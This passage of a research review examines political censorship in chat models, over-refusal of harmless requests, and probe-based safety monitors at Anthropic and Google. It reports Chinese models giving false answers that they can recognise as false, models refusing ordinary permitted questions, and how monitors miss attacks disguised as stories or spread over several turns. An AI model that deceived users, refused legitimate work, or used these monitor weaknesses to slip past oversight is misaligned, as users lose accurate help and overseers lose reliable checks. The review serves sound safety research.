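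| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 25.8% | 11.8% | 0% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% | 0.1% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek and Llama 3.1 actively censor. The evidence about Llama 3.1 is poor because 87.1 per cent of its answers to the milder version were irrelevant or nonsensical, and the refusal rate excludes them. Refusals made up only 3.45 per cent of all its answers. The DeepSeek result provides little evidence about DeepSeek's main model because the researchers tested a Llama model retrained to imitate it. Casademunt and colleagues excluded this retrained model from their study because it produced far fewer falsehoods than the original.

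In another experiment, Yadav and colleagues erased information about politics from the hidden states of two small models. The refusal rate fell from 63.1 to 14.9 per cent in Llama 3.1 and from 21.0 to 9.4 per cent in OLMo. This suggests that detecting politics contributes to refusals in models from American developers too. But the rate again leaves out nonsensical answers, so a model damaged by the erasure could also score low.

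The researchers count only refusals as censorship and deliberately exclude what they call soft censorship, such as leaving out facts or rewriting history. Qwen 2.5 32B therefore looks fairly open on the milder prompts, while the smaller Qwen model in Frank's study answered Chinese questions almost entirely with propaganda.

### The same request in a different country

Changing only the country in a request is a cleaner way to separate political restrictions from general caution. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests about lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, the United States and an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The ten models they tested included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.8 Max.

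Models from Chinese developers were substantially more likely to refuse a request about China than one about the other two places. A model that was only cautious about political organising should have treated all three alike. The comparison between Chinese and American models was inconclusive, but this result does not depend on it.

The gap in refusals between the Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But about 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four would produce a difference at least as large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference was −0.9 points.

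Liu and colleagues also varied the purpose of the requests. Research on Chinese social media has found that censors often tolerate criticism of the government but remove posts that could help people organise. The Chinese models similarly refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. Whether the request supported or opposed the government had less effect on refusals.

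However, the models also refused some requests that only criticised the government. To find out whether they had confused criticism with organising, the researchers asked four Chinese models to classify the same requests by their potential for collective action. The models could distinguish criticism from organising, even though their refusals did not follow that distinction.

This is good evidence that recognition and policy can differ, and it doesn't require probes. Its weakness is that a model may classify a request correctly when asked to, yet not make that distinction when deciding whether to help. Recording the hidden states while the models handled the original requests could show whether the distinction was present then.

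In Chinese, the models refused outright less often and deflected requests more often, so counting only refusals would understate how often they declined to help.

### What a censored model still knows

A model can give a false answer about Tiananmen whether or not it has learned the facts. Casademunt and colleagues used censored Qwen3 models to test how well auditors, who examine models for hidden behaviour, can distinguish the two cases. They wrote 90 test questions on 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen protests, the religious movement Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, and compiled over 1,500 facts that good answers might contain.

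The facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, which answered each question 20 times. The researchers kept a fact only if it appeared at least three times and a second model judged it correct. The score therefore measures agreement with two Western models, which is a reasonable standard for well-documented events but less so for disputed details.

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of the two models, stated 26 per cent of the facts in ten ordinary answers to each question. The most successful auditing method raised this to 73 per cent. The method used no material about the censored subjects, so the model must already have contained many of the missing facts.

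The researchers started with 960 questions and chose those that the larger model, Qwen3-32B, answered least accurately, so the 26 per cent figure does not estimate how honest Qwen is in general. No auditing method eliminated false answers, but the best methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, whose normal answers scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty. Qwen3.5-397B's low score fits the heavy slant that Frank found in smaller models from the same family.

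The censored models could also identify their own false answers. When the researchers presented a model's answer as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, the model did this almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini. If the false answers had reflected what the model had learned, it should have done much worse.

Casademunt and colleagues trained probes on pairs of identical statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. One statement in each pair followed an instruction to be accurate, and the other followed an instruction to be inaccurate. In the smaller model, these probes detected falsehoods about China nearly as well as asking the model did, but in the larger model they did worse. The main doubt about Frank's probes is that they may have succeeded by detecting China as a subject. These probes can't have done so, because their training pairs had nothing to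 do with China.

Other researchers have begun to use censorship in the same way. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for deception, includes questions about subjects censored in China and uses a language model to label each answer as truthful, deceptive or a refusal. It then discards the refusals and keeps the rest, including slanted and false answers that a count of refusals would miss.

### Is the sensitivity there before post-training?

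Frank believes that post-training teaches a model what to do with sensitive topics and leaves its knowledge largely intact. The facts recovered from Qwen support the claim that the knowledge remains. To test whether post-training teaches the behaviour, researchers need to look at base models, which have not had post-training.

One independent researcher ran a small test on GPT-2, a base model, using 20 prompts of the form "Socialism is" or "Cloning is", with five each on politically controversial, morally controversial, neutral abstract and neutral concrete subjects. The hidden states were all very similar because every prompt had the same structure. After the researcher subtracted their average, the main division in the last layer was between abstract or social subjects and concrete, physical ones. No clear axis separated controversial subjects from neutral ones, and the model's predictions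 for the next word did not differ between the groups.

This fits the idea that post-training creates a category of controversial topics, but the evidence is very weak. With five prompts per group, the experiment could easily miss a real difference. The researcher also looked for the most prominent pattern, and controversy could be a less prominent one that a trained probe would find. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and a topic that divides Americans is not the same as one that the Chinese state censors.

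The slant in Chinese answers may arise before post-training. Yang and colleagues found that asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of an answer that followed the government's account. (If 10 per cent of English answers followed it, tripling the odds would raise the share to 25 per cent.) The effect appeared in every model, including the two from outside China, Mistral's Pixtral and Meta's Llama. Chinese post-training can't easily explain the effect in those two.

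An older comparison suggests the same thing. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 gave about 1.5 times as many propaganda-biased answers in Chinese as OpenAI's o3-mini-high, and that the gap disappeared in English. But OpenAI's model also used some of the Chinese government's terms when it answered in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China.

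Both models may have learned such terms from their training text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of state media on the web, found that these outlets supply a substantial share of the online text in several languages that have little of it, reaching 17.8 per cent for Uyghur. A model trained on such text could learn a government's account of events before post-training begins.

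The refusals are less likely to come from pretraining text. Web pages in Chinese may repeat the official account of Tiananmen, but few of them contain an assistant declining to discuss it. Post-training is therefore probably why GLM-Z1 answers in English but refuses in Chinese, even if it doesn't explain all of the slant in other models' answers.

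## Do models react to a sensitive word or to the meaning of the sentence?

A programmer who asks "How do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a program. Someone who asks "How can I make sure my neighbour never wakes up?" may be planning a murder, although the question contains no violent word. A model that reacted only to violent words would refuse the first question and answer the second, while a model that reacted to meaning would do the opposite.

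"How do I kill my neighbour?" can't reveal which of these a model does, because its wording and its meaning are both violent. A full comparison needs four questions:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Violent word | How do I kill a Python process? | How do I kill my neighbour? |
| No violent word | How do I close a Python process? | How can I make sure my neighbour never wakes up? |

Chat models respond to meaning, but alarming words still lead them to refuse some harmless questions. Probes trained on the models' hidden states can depend much more on wording than the models themselves do.

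### Harmless questions that models refuse

*XSTest* (2023) tests whether models refuse safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Bocconi University, where some of its developers worked, describes it as the first dataset designed for this purpose. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, including homonyms (words with more than one meaning, such as "kill"), figurative language and questions about privacy. It also has 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts alone.

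*XSTest* attributes false refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models are too sensitive to certain safety-related words and phrases. It also found that one version of Meta's Llama 2 explained how to blow up a balloon or hammer in a tack, while another called the same questions "not meaningful". System prompts changed how often models refused, but not reliably.

Measuring the effect of alarming words also requires harmless requests that sound harmless. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a model refused every harmful request with or without alarming words, but it refused 59 per cent of the harmless requests that sounded alarming and 8 per cent of those that did not. Alarming words might also make a model more likely to refuse harmful requests, but this test could not detect that effect because the model already refused all of them without such words.

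*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the newest models rarely fail older tests such as XSTest, so these tests no longer reveal much about them. Claude Opus 5 still refused 6.2 per cent of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, the difficult part of a collection of machine-written prompts, and a separate classifier blocked another 17.4 per cent. Most of the false refusals that a user would attribute to the model therefore came from the classifier, and the model's hidden states can't explain those.

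Refusal rates on biology prompts vary widely. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on twelve harmless biology prompts, five times each, and the model refused 91.7 per cent of the time. On the full set of prompts, which includes borderline ones, DeepSeek R1 refused none and Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6 per cent. Some of those prompts may deserve a refusal, so a lower rate is not necessarily better. Reframing the prompts raised the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro from 0.6 to 86.7 per cent.

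In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models refused none of 1,490 requests about laboratory protocols, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1 per cent. Results vary so much between sets of prompts that a single false-refusal rate for a model means little. These figures also can't show whether particular words caused the refusals or whether a developer had chosen to restrict the whole subject.

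Wording can matter even when the vocabulary barely changes. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. In a task about autonomy, it refused 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 per cent when the sure outcome came first. Both orders present the same choice, so the meaning of the request can't explain the difference. The researchers could not find the cause, because the safety filter gave no reason for its refusals.

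### Does a model refuse because it has misread the question?

A model might refuse the programmer because it wrongly represents her question as harmful, or it might represent the question as harmless and refuse anyway. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of each possibility in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

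Chat software adds markers after a user's last word to show that the user's turn has ended. Zhao and colleagues recorded hidden states at the user's last token and at the last of these markers. At each position, they averaged the hidden states of harmful prompts that the model refused and of harmless ones that it answered. They then scored other prompts by their cosine similarity to the two averages:

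score = similarity to refused harmful prompts − similarity to answered harmless prompts

For example, a prompt with a similarity of 0.4 to the harmful average and 0.7 to the harmless one would score −0.3, making it closer to the harmless prompts. Models mostly refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so ordinary prompts can't show whether the score measures harm or refusal. The researchers therefore looked at exceptions, including harmless XSTest prompts that the models had refused. These prompts were closer to the harmless average at the user's last token but closer to the refused average at the final marker. Harmful prompts that the models had answered showed the reverse pattern.

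When Zhao and colleagues averaged the scores at the user's last token over all layers, they classified 78.5 to 100 per cent of the refused harmless prompts as harmless, depending on the model. So the models seem to have represented most of these prompts as harmless and refused them anyway.

The researchers also used steering to test whether harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. Adding either direction can make a model refuse an ordinary request, so refusals alone don't distinguish them. The researchers therefore followed each prompt with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For harmless prompts, where the answer is normally "No", adding the harmfulness direction made Qwen2 switch to "Certainly", as expected if the model now treated the prompt as harmful. Adding the refusal direction mostly left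 the answer at "No".

The separation is convincing for these models, but they are small and several generations old. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different datasets, so the harmfulness direction may partly encode differences in style. XSTest's safe prompts are full of alarming vocabulary and still scored as harmless, so the direction doesn't merely encode violent words.

False refusals may also have more than one cause. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied a different kind of mistake in Llama 3.1 8B. The model sometimes refused harmless tasks, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" or translating a question about chlorine gas, because of the text it had to work on. These requests mention violence without asking for help with it.

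For each task, Maskey and colleagues took the average hidden state of the harmless prompts that the model refused and subtracted the average for the harmless prompts it answered. At layer 17, the resulting directions had an average similarity of only 0.41 to the direction for refusing harmful requests. They also differed from task to task, so a false refusal in translation may work differently inside the model from one in sentiment analysis.

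Maskey and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish false refusals from justified ones, and it succeeded from the earliest layers. They warn that this result may mean very little, because the two groups of prompts came from different datasets and used different vocabulary.

### Softened paraphrases

A model can also react to a sensitive word by replacing it. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What's Taboo for You?* with 599 English expressions from dictionaries of slang and offensive language. They focused on racist slurs against Black people, homophobic and transphobic terms, and misogynistic language. They balanced the selection by severity, using the dictionaries' notes on how impolite or informal each expression was.

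The researchers collected 23,347 sentences containing these expressions from a large body of web text. They asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each sentence three times, without telling it to change the tone. It refused only 232 of about 70,000 requests. One sentence used a homophobic slur as a greeting, followed by a question about the risk of catching HIV. All three paraphrases kept the question and dropped the slur, though one kept a vulgar sexual phrase.

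Ten linguists then rated a sample of original and paraphrased sentences without knowing which were which. They used four levels: formal or polite (1), informal (2), derogatory (3) and taboo (4), which meant obscene or profane. The table shows how the paraphrases compared with the originals:

| Original sentence | Paraphrases at the same level | Average change in level |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
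| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.7 |

About half of the taboo sentences became informal. Some of this shift was inevitable, because a sentence at the top level can't move up. But if the linguists had merely rated sentences inconsistently, about as many would have moved from informal to taboo as the other way, and a statistical test rejected that symmetry (p < 0.0001). Ferrara and colleagues report the changes by severity but not by target, so the study can't show whether the model softens racist language more than homophobic language.

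Ferrara and colleagues attribute the softening to the training that makes models avoid harmful language. That is plausible, but they did not test a model without this training. They also did not ask people to paraphrase the same sentences, and people might well replace slurs too.

The study also gives some indication of how much of a sentence's offensiveness lies in its words. Simple classifiers that only count words, trained on the linguists' ratings, matched those ratings 40 to 55 per cent of the time. Six open language models, which had no such training, matched them 35 to 52 per cent of the time. Neither group did well, and reading the whole sentence gave the language models no clear advantage.

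### Probes that learn the wording

Because models seem to represent harmfulness, researchers have trained probes to detect malicious requests from hidden states. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested such probes on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of ordinary instructions. On new prompts from the same sets, the probes were more than 98 per cent accurate.

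The probes' accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on two datasets of harmful prompts they were not trained on. A probe on Gemma 3 27B did worst, falling from 99.4 per cent to zero on one dataset because it classified every harmful prompt as harmless. A badly chosen cut-off can't fully explain this, because the same probe flagged about 10 per cent of unfamiliar harmless prompts as harmful.

To find out what the probes had learned instead, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of prompts but keep their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless prompts to break up the instruction pattern, the probes classified 83 to 100 per cent of them correctly, which showed that they had learned how harmful prompts tend to be phrased.

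Trigger words also caused false alarms in the probes, which flagged 40 to 80 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts. A simpler classifier that counted words and short phrases, without using a language model, scored between 84 and 100 per cent on the original datasets, so the probes' high scores there were not evidence that they had detected meaning. A null control with shuffled labels would not have exposed this problem.

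When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly 96.5 to 100 per cent of the time. They conclude that the models can recognise harm and that the probes fail to use this ability. This is plausible, but they report these scores only for the original datasets, where the models might also have relied on phrasing. Questions about making "a bread" or killing a Python process would have been a harder test.

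Wang and colleagues go too far when they also consider this weakness inherent to probing. Each of their probes was trained on only one harmful dataset, and style is often the easiest way to tell two datasets apart. Zhao and colleagues used hidden states to identify most of the refused XSTest prompts as harmless, although they used different examples and averaged over layers. Hidden states can thus contain information about harmfulness even when a particular probe has learned something else.

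Training on more varied data seems to help. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 collections of attacks and ordinary chats, and repeatedly tested a probe on a collection they had left out of its training. Their Llama 3.1 8B probe reached an AUC of 0.81 on one of the harmful datasets where Wang's probes had failed. AUC and accuracy are different measures, but this is clearly better than chance.

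David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, raised that score to 0.91 by adding an instruction after the user's message that told the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. The average gain over nine datasets was 3.8 points. Telling the model to classify inputs as "A" or "B", without explaining the letters, produced a gain of 3.6 points, so the request to classify apparently mattered more than the mention of malice. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

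### A claim and its negation

A stricter test uses sentences with nearly the same words but opposite meanings. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, wrote 625 pairs of harmful and safe statements that differ by a negation. In one pair, the harmful statement is that Black people are inferior and the safe one is that they are not. Both contain "inferior", so a detector that looked for that word would treat them alike. Looking for "not" would help little, since it appears in 52.8 per cent of the harmful statements and 47.5 per cent of the safe ones.

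The researchers added "Yes" and "No" to each statement and trained a linear probe without telling it which statements were harmful. If p₁ is the probe's score for a statement followed by "Yes", and p₂ its score for the same statement followed by "No", training makes this sum small:

(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. The first part is zero when they add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. Two scores of 0.5 would also add up to 1 without distinguishing the answers, so the second part penalises them and favours a score close to 0 for one answer.

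Sadiekh and colleagues then calculated a contradiction index for each pair:

index = (safe with "Yes" × harmful with "Yes") + (safe with "No" × harmful with "No")

A low index means that the probe gives opposite answers for the two statements. If the safe statement scores 0.92 for "Yes" and 0.08 for "No", and the harmful one scores 0.14 for "Yes" and 0.86 for "No", the index is about 0.20. If the probe answers "Yes" to both, with scores of 0.85 and 0.88, the index is about 0.77.

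The probes separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75 per cent accuracy in 28 per cent of the layers of models with at least 2 billion parameters, but in only 1.6 per cent of the layers of smaller models. These figures also cover a second dataset, in which many pairs differ by rewording, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Some layers of the larger models therefore distinguish a claim from its opposite, but most don't do so clearly enough for this kind of probe.

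As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by an average of 0.32, compared with a difference of 0.07 between the two ways of writing pairs. A meaningless token in the same place did not have the same effect as "not", so the probes were responding to how "not" changes the meaning of a sentence. The averages include only the layers where the method worked, defined as those that reached at least 62.5 per cent accuracy.

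The probes may be detecting truth rather than harm. The harmful statements in these examples are false and the safe ones are true, and earlier researchers had designed this type of probe to find truth. One way to test this is to use true statements that would help somebody commit a crime. The probes should group these with the safe statements if they detect truth, and with the harmful ones if they detect harm.

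### When words can stand in for meaning

A list of words is a fair substitute for meaning when nearly every text that contains the words has the meaning of interest, and few texts have that meaning without them. The same list can therefore work in one place and fail in another. Suppose that a filter flags every message containing "kill". On a site where 900 of 1,000 such messages are threats, it is right 90 per cent of the time. On a programming forum where 990 of 1,000 are about computer processes and the rest are threats, it is right 1 per cent of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

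Word lists work best for identifying topics. A text that contains "mortgage" and "invoice" is very probably about money, whether the writer is for or against borrowing. Slurs are also fairly reliable signs of offensive language, but a list can't distinguish an insult from a report of one. Word lists are much worse at detecting harm, because harm depends on what somebody wants to do, and people can describe that in ordinary words. Terms such as "death tax" can mislead about which side a writer is on when the writer quotes them to criticise them.

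A high score on ordinary text can't establish that a substitute is safe to use, because sensitive words and sensitive meanings usually occur together there. Useful test cases separate the two, such as homonyms, quotations, negations and threats in polite language. If a supposed violence detector flags the programmer's question and misses the one about the neighbour, it is detecting vocabulary, however well it did on its training data.

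## Why does safety research use these categories, and do monitors built on them work?

Safety researchers want to know when a model deceives its users or helps somebody build a weapon. Many of their experiments instead use categories such as finance, politics and offensive language, because these are easier to label, check and publish. A monitor can identify a conversation's topic accurately with very little computation. Detecting harm is harder, and where harm is rare, most of the alarms from even a good monitor may be false.

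### Why researchers choose these categories

Labelled text on ordinary subjects is plentiful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, gathered 113 text datasets, each labelled with answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a historical figure was a politician. If no suitable dataset exists, a language model can write one. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, had GPT-5.6 Luna write 10,000 exchanges and label the topic of each passage.

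Existing labels may not match what a study needs to measure, though. Liartis and colleagues could not use the original labels on the tweets they collected for *Explain the Flag*. The Greek labels covered toxic language in general, and many English tweets labelled harmless were clearly derogatory by their definition, so they recruited 18 people to relabel 1,600 tweets.

A topic is also easier to check than an intention. A reader can see that a paragraph is about invoices, but to call a statement deceptive, a researcher has to rule out an honest mistake. Mallagundla and Patel chose the topics of each exchange before GPT-5.6 Luna wrote it, so they knew the correct labels in advance. *Telling FIBS* had to rely on a language model to judge which answers were deceptive. None of these studies measured how much more reliable topic labels are, and some topics overlap. A memo about staffing could count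 as a company document or as human resources, and Mallagundla and Patel's detectors performed worst on those two topics.

Ordinary text is safe to publish. Mallagundla and Patel released their exchanges, code and trained detectors so that others can check the work, whereas releasing a similar collection of detailed answers about chemical weapons could help someone make them. But ordinary text may be too easy to classify, because topics such as invoices and medical advice have different vocabularies. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out that requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble requests from people defending against one.

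Companies also write their policies by subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's classifiers on artificial examples based on a policy about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also describe a filter at OpenAI whose first stage checks only whether a text is related to biology.

This objection is the most serious, because these policies forbid help with harm and most questions about biology are harmless. In tests at Google, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary coding prompts but 6.71 per cent of harmless questions about computer security. Someone who asks about a sensitive topic for a good reason is therefore much more likely to be flagged than someone who asks about an ordinary one.

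### How a monitor reads a model while it works

A chat model has to compute hidden states for every token before it can choose the next one. The monitor that Cunningham and colleagues built is a linear probe that scores each token's hidden states for harmful content. One odd token can score high by chance, so the monitor keeps a running average:

new average = α × this token's score + (1 − α) × old average

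Suppose α is 0.5, the average starts at 0 and the alarm goes off above 2. If four tokens score −2, −2, 4 and −2, the averages are −1, −1.5, 1.25 and −0.375, so the single high score doesn't set off the alarm. If the fourth token also scores 4, the average rises to 2.625 and the alarm goes off. The software can then stop the answer or send the exchange to a slower check. If the alarm doesn't go off, the model writes another token and the monitor repeats the calculation.

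Training such a monitor is awkward because each label describes a whole exchange. Two conversations might open with the same chemistry homework, and only one might go on to ask about a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50 per cent for the shared opening, although it is harmless in both. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each position in the text its own weight in the training error:

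weight = e^(score at this position) / (sum of e^score over all positions)

If an opening scores −4 and a later passage scores 2, their weights are about 0.0025 and 0.9975. The probe can then classify the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight, so training penalizes it heavily.

A second model that monitored the conversation would have to process all the text itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that even a small one, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token. A probe that reads 4,096 numbers from each of 46 layers of the chat model needs one multiplication and one addition per number, or about 377,000 operations (2 × 46 × 4,096). That is about 21,000 times fewer, because the probe reuses numbers the chat model has already computed.

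### Following seven business topics

Mallagundla and Patel, of the company Mercity, built a monitor for assistants that should keep to one job, such as a phone company's billing assistant that should not give legal advice. It gives every token one of seven labels: enterprise documents, general news, customer service, legal, financial, human resources or healthcare. Only the financial label matches one of the four categories in the senator sentence.

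The title of their paper refers to prefill, in which a model reads a finished text in a single pass, and decode, in which it writes one token at a time. In a left-to-right model, later tokens never affect earlier hidden states, so a sentence has the same hidden states whether the model reads it or writes it. Mallagundla and Patel could therefore train a monitor on finished exchanges, where they had a label for each passage, and run it on answers as the model wrote them. The main test was whether a monitor trained on GPT-5.6 Luna's prose would work on another model's.

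The researchers took hidden states from the last ten layers of two small Google models, Gemma 3 1B and 4B. Most exchanges covered several topics, averaging 2.65, and a quarter of those with more than one topic changed subject without a signal such as "On a separate note". The researchers trained three kinds of small neural network as detectors. A GRU keeps a running summary of earlier tokens, a ConvNeXt processes a window of the last 379 tokens, and a Transformer can use the whole exchange.

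Their main score, F1, combines precision (the share of tokens given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of tokens deserving a label that get it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On 1,500 exchanges kept out of training, F1 scores averaged over the seven topics ranged from 94.0 to 97.5 per cent, except for four weaker results on the larger model. Financial text was neither the easiest nor the hardest topic.

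The researchers then had the Gemma models answer 1,000 of the test prompts. Nobody had labelled these answers, so they checked whether the label assigned to each token was among the topics the prompt asked for. It was for 90 to 98 per cent of tokens with every method of choosing inputs except the crudest. Random labels would score about 38 per cent, since the average exchange covers 2.65 of the seven topics.

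A detector could also score well by predicting the topics from the prompt, whatever the answer contained. To test this, Mallagundla and Patel cut one requested topic out of finished answers but left it in the prompt. On average, the detectors labelled only 1 to 4 per cent of tokens with the missing topic, so they were mostly responding to the answer.

The detectors did less well at finding every topic. On GPT-5.6 Luna's answers, even detectors with the crudest inputs found all the requested topics in 95 to 99 per cent of cases. On Gemma 3 4B's answers, the figure ranged from 34 to 86 per cent, depending on the detector and its inputs. Mallagundla and Patel think most of the drop occurs because Gemma omits topics when a prompt asks for several. Such omissions may explain part of the drop, but all the detectors labelled Gemma's answers to the same prompts, so the 52-point spread must come largely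 from the detectors.

The seven labels do not include "none of these". When the researchers inserted jokes and small talk into answers, the detectors mostly labelled them general news. A drop in a detector's confidence could often reveal the insertions, but one type of ConvNeXt was about as confident about them as about real text (an AUC of 0.54 on the smaller model and 0.51 on the larger one). A billing assistant that began to preach would get a business label too. To catch this, the monitor would need a label for religion or for text that fits none of the seven.

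### Do sparse autoencoders improve a monitor?

Mallagundla and Patel gave most of their detectors features from sparse autoencoders. For comparison, they trained the same detectors on the raw hidden states. The F1 scores for Gemma 3 4B show little difference between the best versions of each:

| Input from each of ten layers | GRU | ConvNeXt | Transformer | Detector parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
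| 150 features with the highest total activation | 87.4 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 1.4–3.6 million |
| 150 features that best separate the topics | 96.4 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 1.4–3.6 million |
| Each token's own 150 strongest features | 92.4 | 97.1 | 94.0 | 14.9–42.5 million |
| Raw hidden states | 96.3 | 97.5 | 94.9 | 7.6–20.7 million |

Mallagundla and Patel conclude that the autoencoders keep the detector small but do not improve accuracy. The last column overstates the saving because it leaves out the 3.84 million parameters needed to compute the 1,500 chosen features. Including them, the autoencoder-based detectors have 5.2 to 7.4 million parameters, compared with 7.6 to 20.7 million for detectors that use raw hidden states. Both sizes are tiny compared with a 4-billion-parameter model. Unlike raw hidden states, the features have names that a person can inspect.

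These detectors are neural networks that combine many tokens, so the comparison does not test sparse autoencoders against a plain linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues ran that test on their 113 sets of text, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between the two answers. The alternatives included an ordinary linear probe on the hidden state and four other standard methods.

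If a researcher tries dozens of autoencoders and reports the best test score, the autoencoders can look better by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by using separate validation data to choose the best method for each dataset. They did this once with autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without, then compared the test scores of the two choices. With plenty of data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test score.

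Autoencoder probes did not consistently outperform ordinary probes when the training data were poor, although the researchers had expected them to. The tests cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, or flipped up to half of the labels. On eight sets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language, the autoencoder probes often did worse than the ordinary ones. This last result is the strongest reason here not to use autoencoder probes in a monitor, because monitors constantly process unfamiliar text.

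Autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows which category to look for. Jiang and colleagues hid ten artificial texts with odd combinations of traits, such as conservative economic opinions in an academic tone, among 990 ordinary ones. Their autoencoder method found the combinations, while a language model given the same texts found them in only some of ten reshuffled versions. Using autoencoder features instead of a language model to compare the answers of different chat models also cost two to eight times less. A developer could use this method to search for an unexpected link between politics and tone, then train an ordinary probe to monitor it.

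### Probes in Claude and Gemini

Anthropic's earlier safeguard used separate models to read the text. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), these models added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the chat model and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of conversations. In the newer system, a linear probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

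Cunningham and colleagues tried this on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe sent on about 5.5 per cent of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that read every exchange. They present the refusal rate as a large improvement on 0.38 per cent, but their table lists 0.073 per cent for the older design and 0.036 per cent for a two-stage system without a probe. The saving in computation is therefore much clearer than any reduction in refusals.

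The evidence on security is also thin. People paid to break the new system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the single classifier. That is too few weaknesses to rank the systems. Used alone, the probe flagged harmless science questions more often than the classifiers did.

Anthropic also uses probes against computer crime. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was using them to flag misuse while Claude writes. Anthropic warned that its new controls would "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work", according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).

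Google has put probes into public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues report tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash in which probes read only the user's prompt, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost of a language model. Their results, as error rates, show how much a probe's design matters:

| Error | Selected probe | Simple linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary coding prompt | 0.7% | 1.05% | 0.3% |
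| Flags a harmless security question | 6.71% | 11.41% | 14.09% |
| Misses a short attack request | 8.58% | 13.69% | 8.58% |
| Misses one in a very long prompt | 3.03% | 99.13% | 6.06% |
| Misses one that builds up over several turns | 26.25% | 63.32% | 13.51% |
| Misses one disguised as a story | 42.46% | 47.56% | 20.65% |

The simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. A harmful request of ten tokens barely changes the average in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, so the probe missed nearly all such requests. The selected probe instead averages scores over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It was trained only on short prompts, which is useful because training another probe on long prompts took 22 times the resources.

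The error rates also depend on how Kramár and colleagues weighted different mistakes when they set the alarm's threshold. They gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack 5 and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. They consider occasional false alarms on harmless security questions acceptable, though people who often ask such questions, such as security teachers, might disagree.

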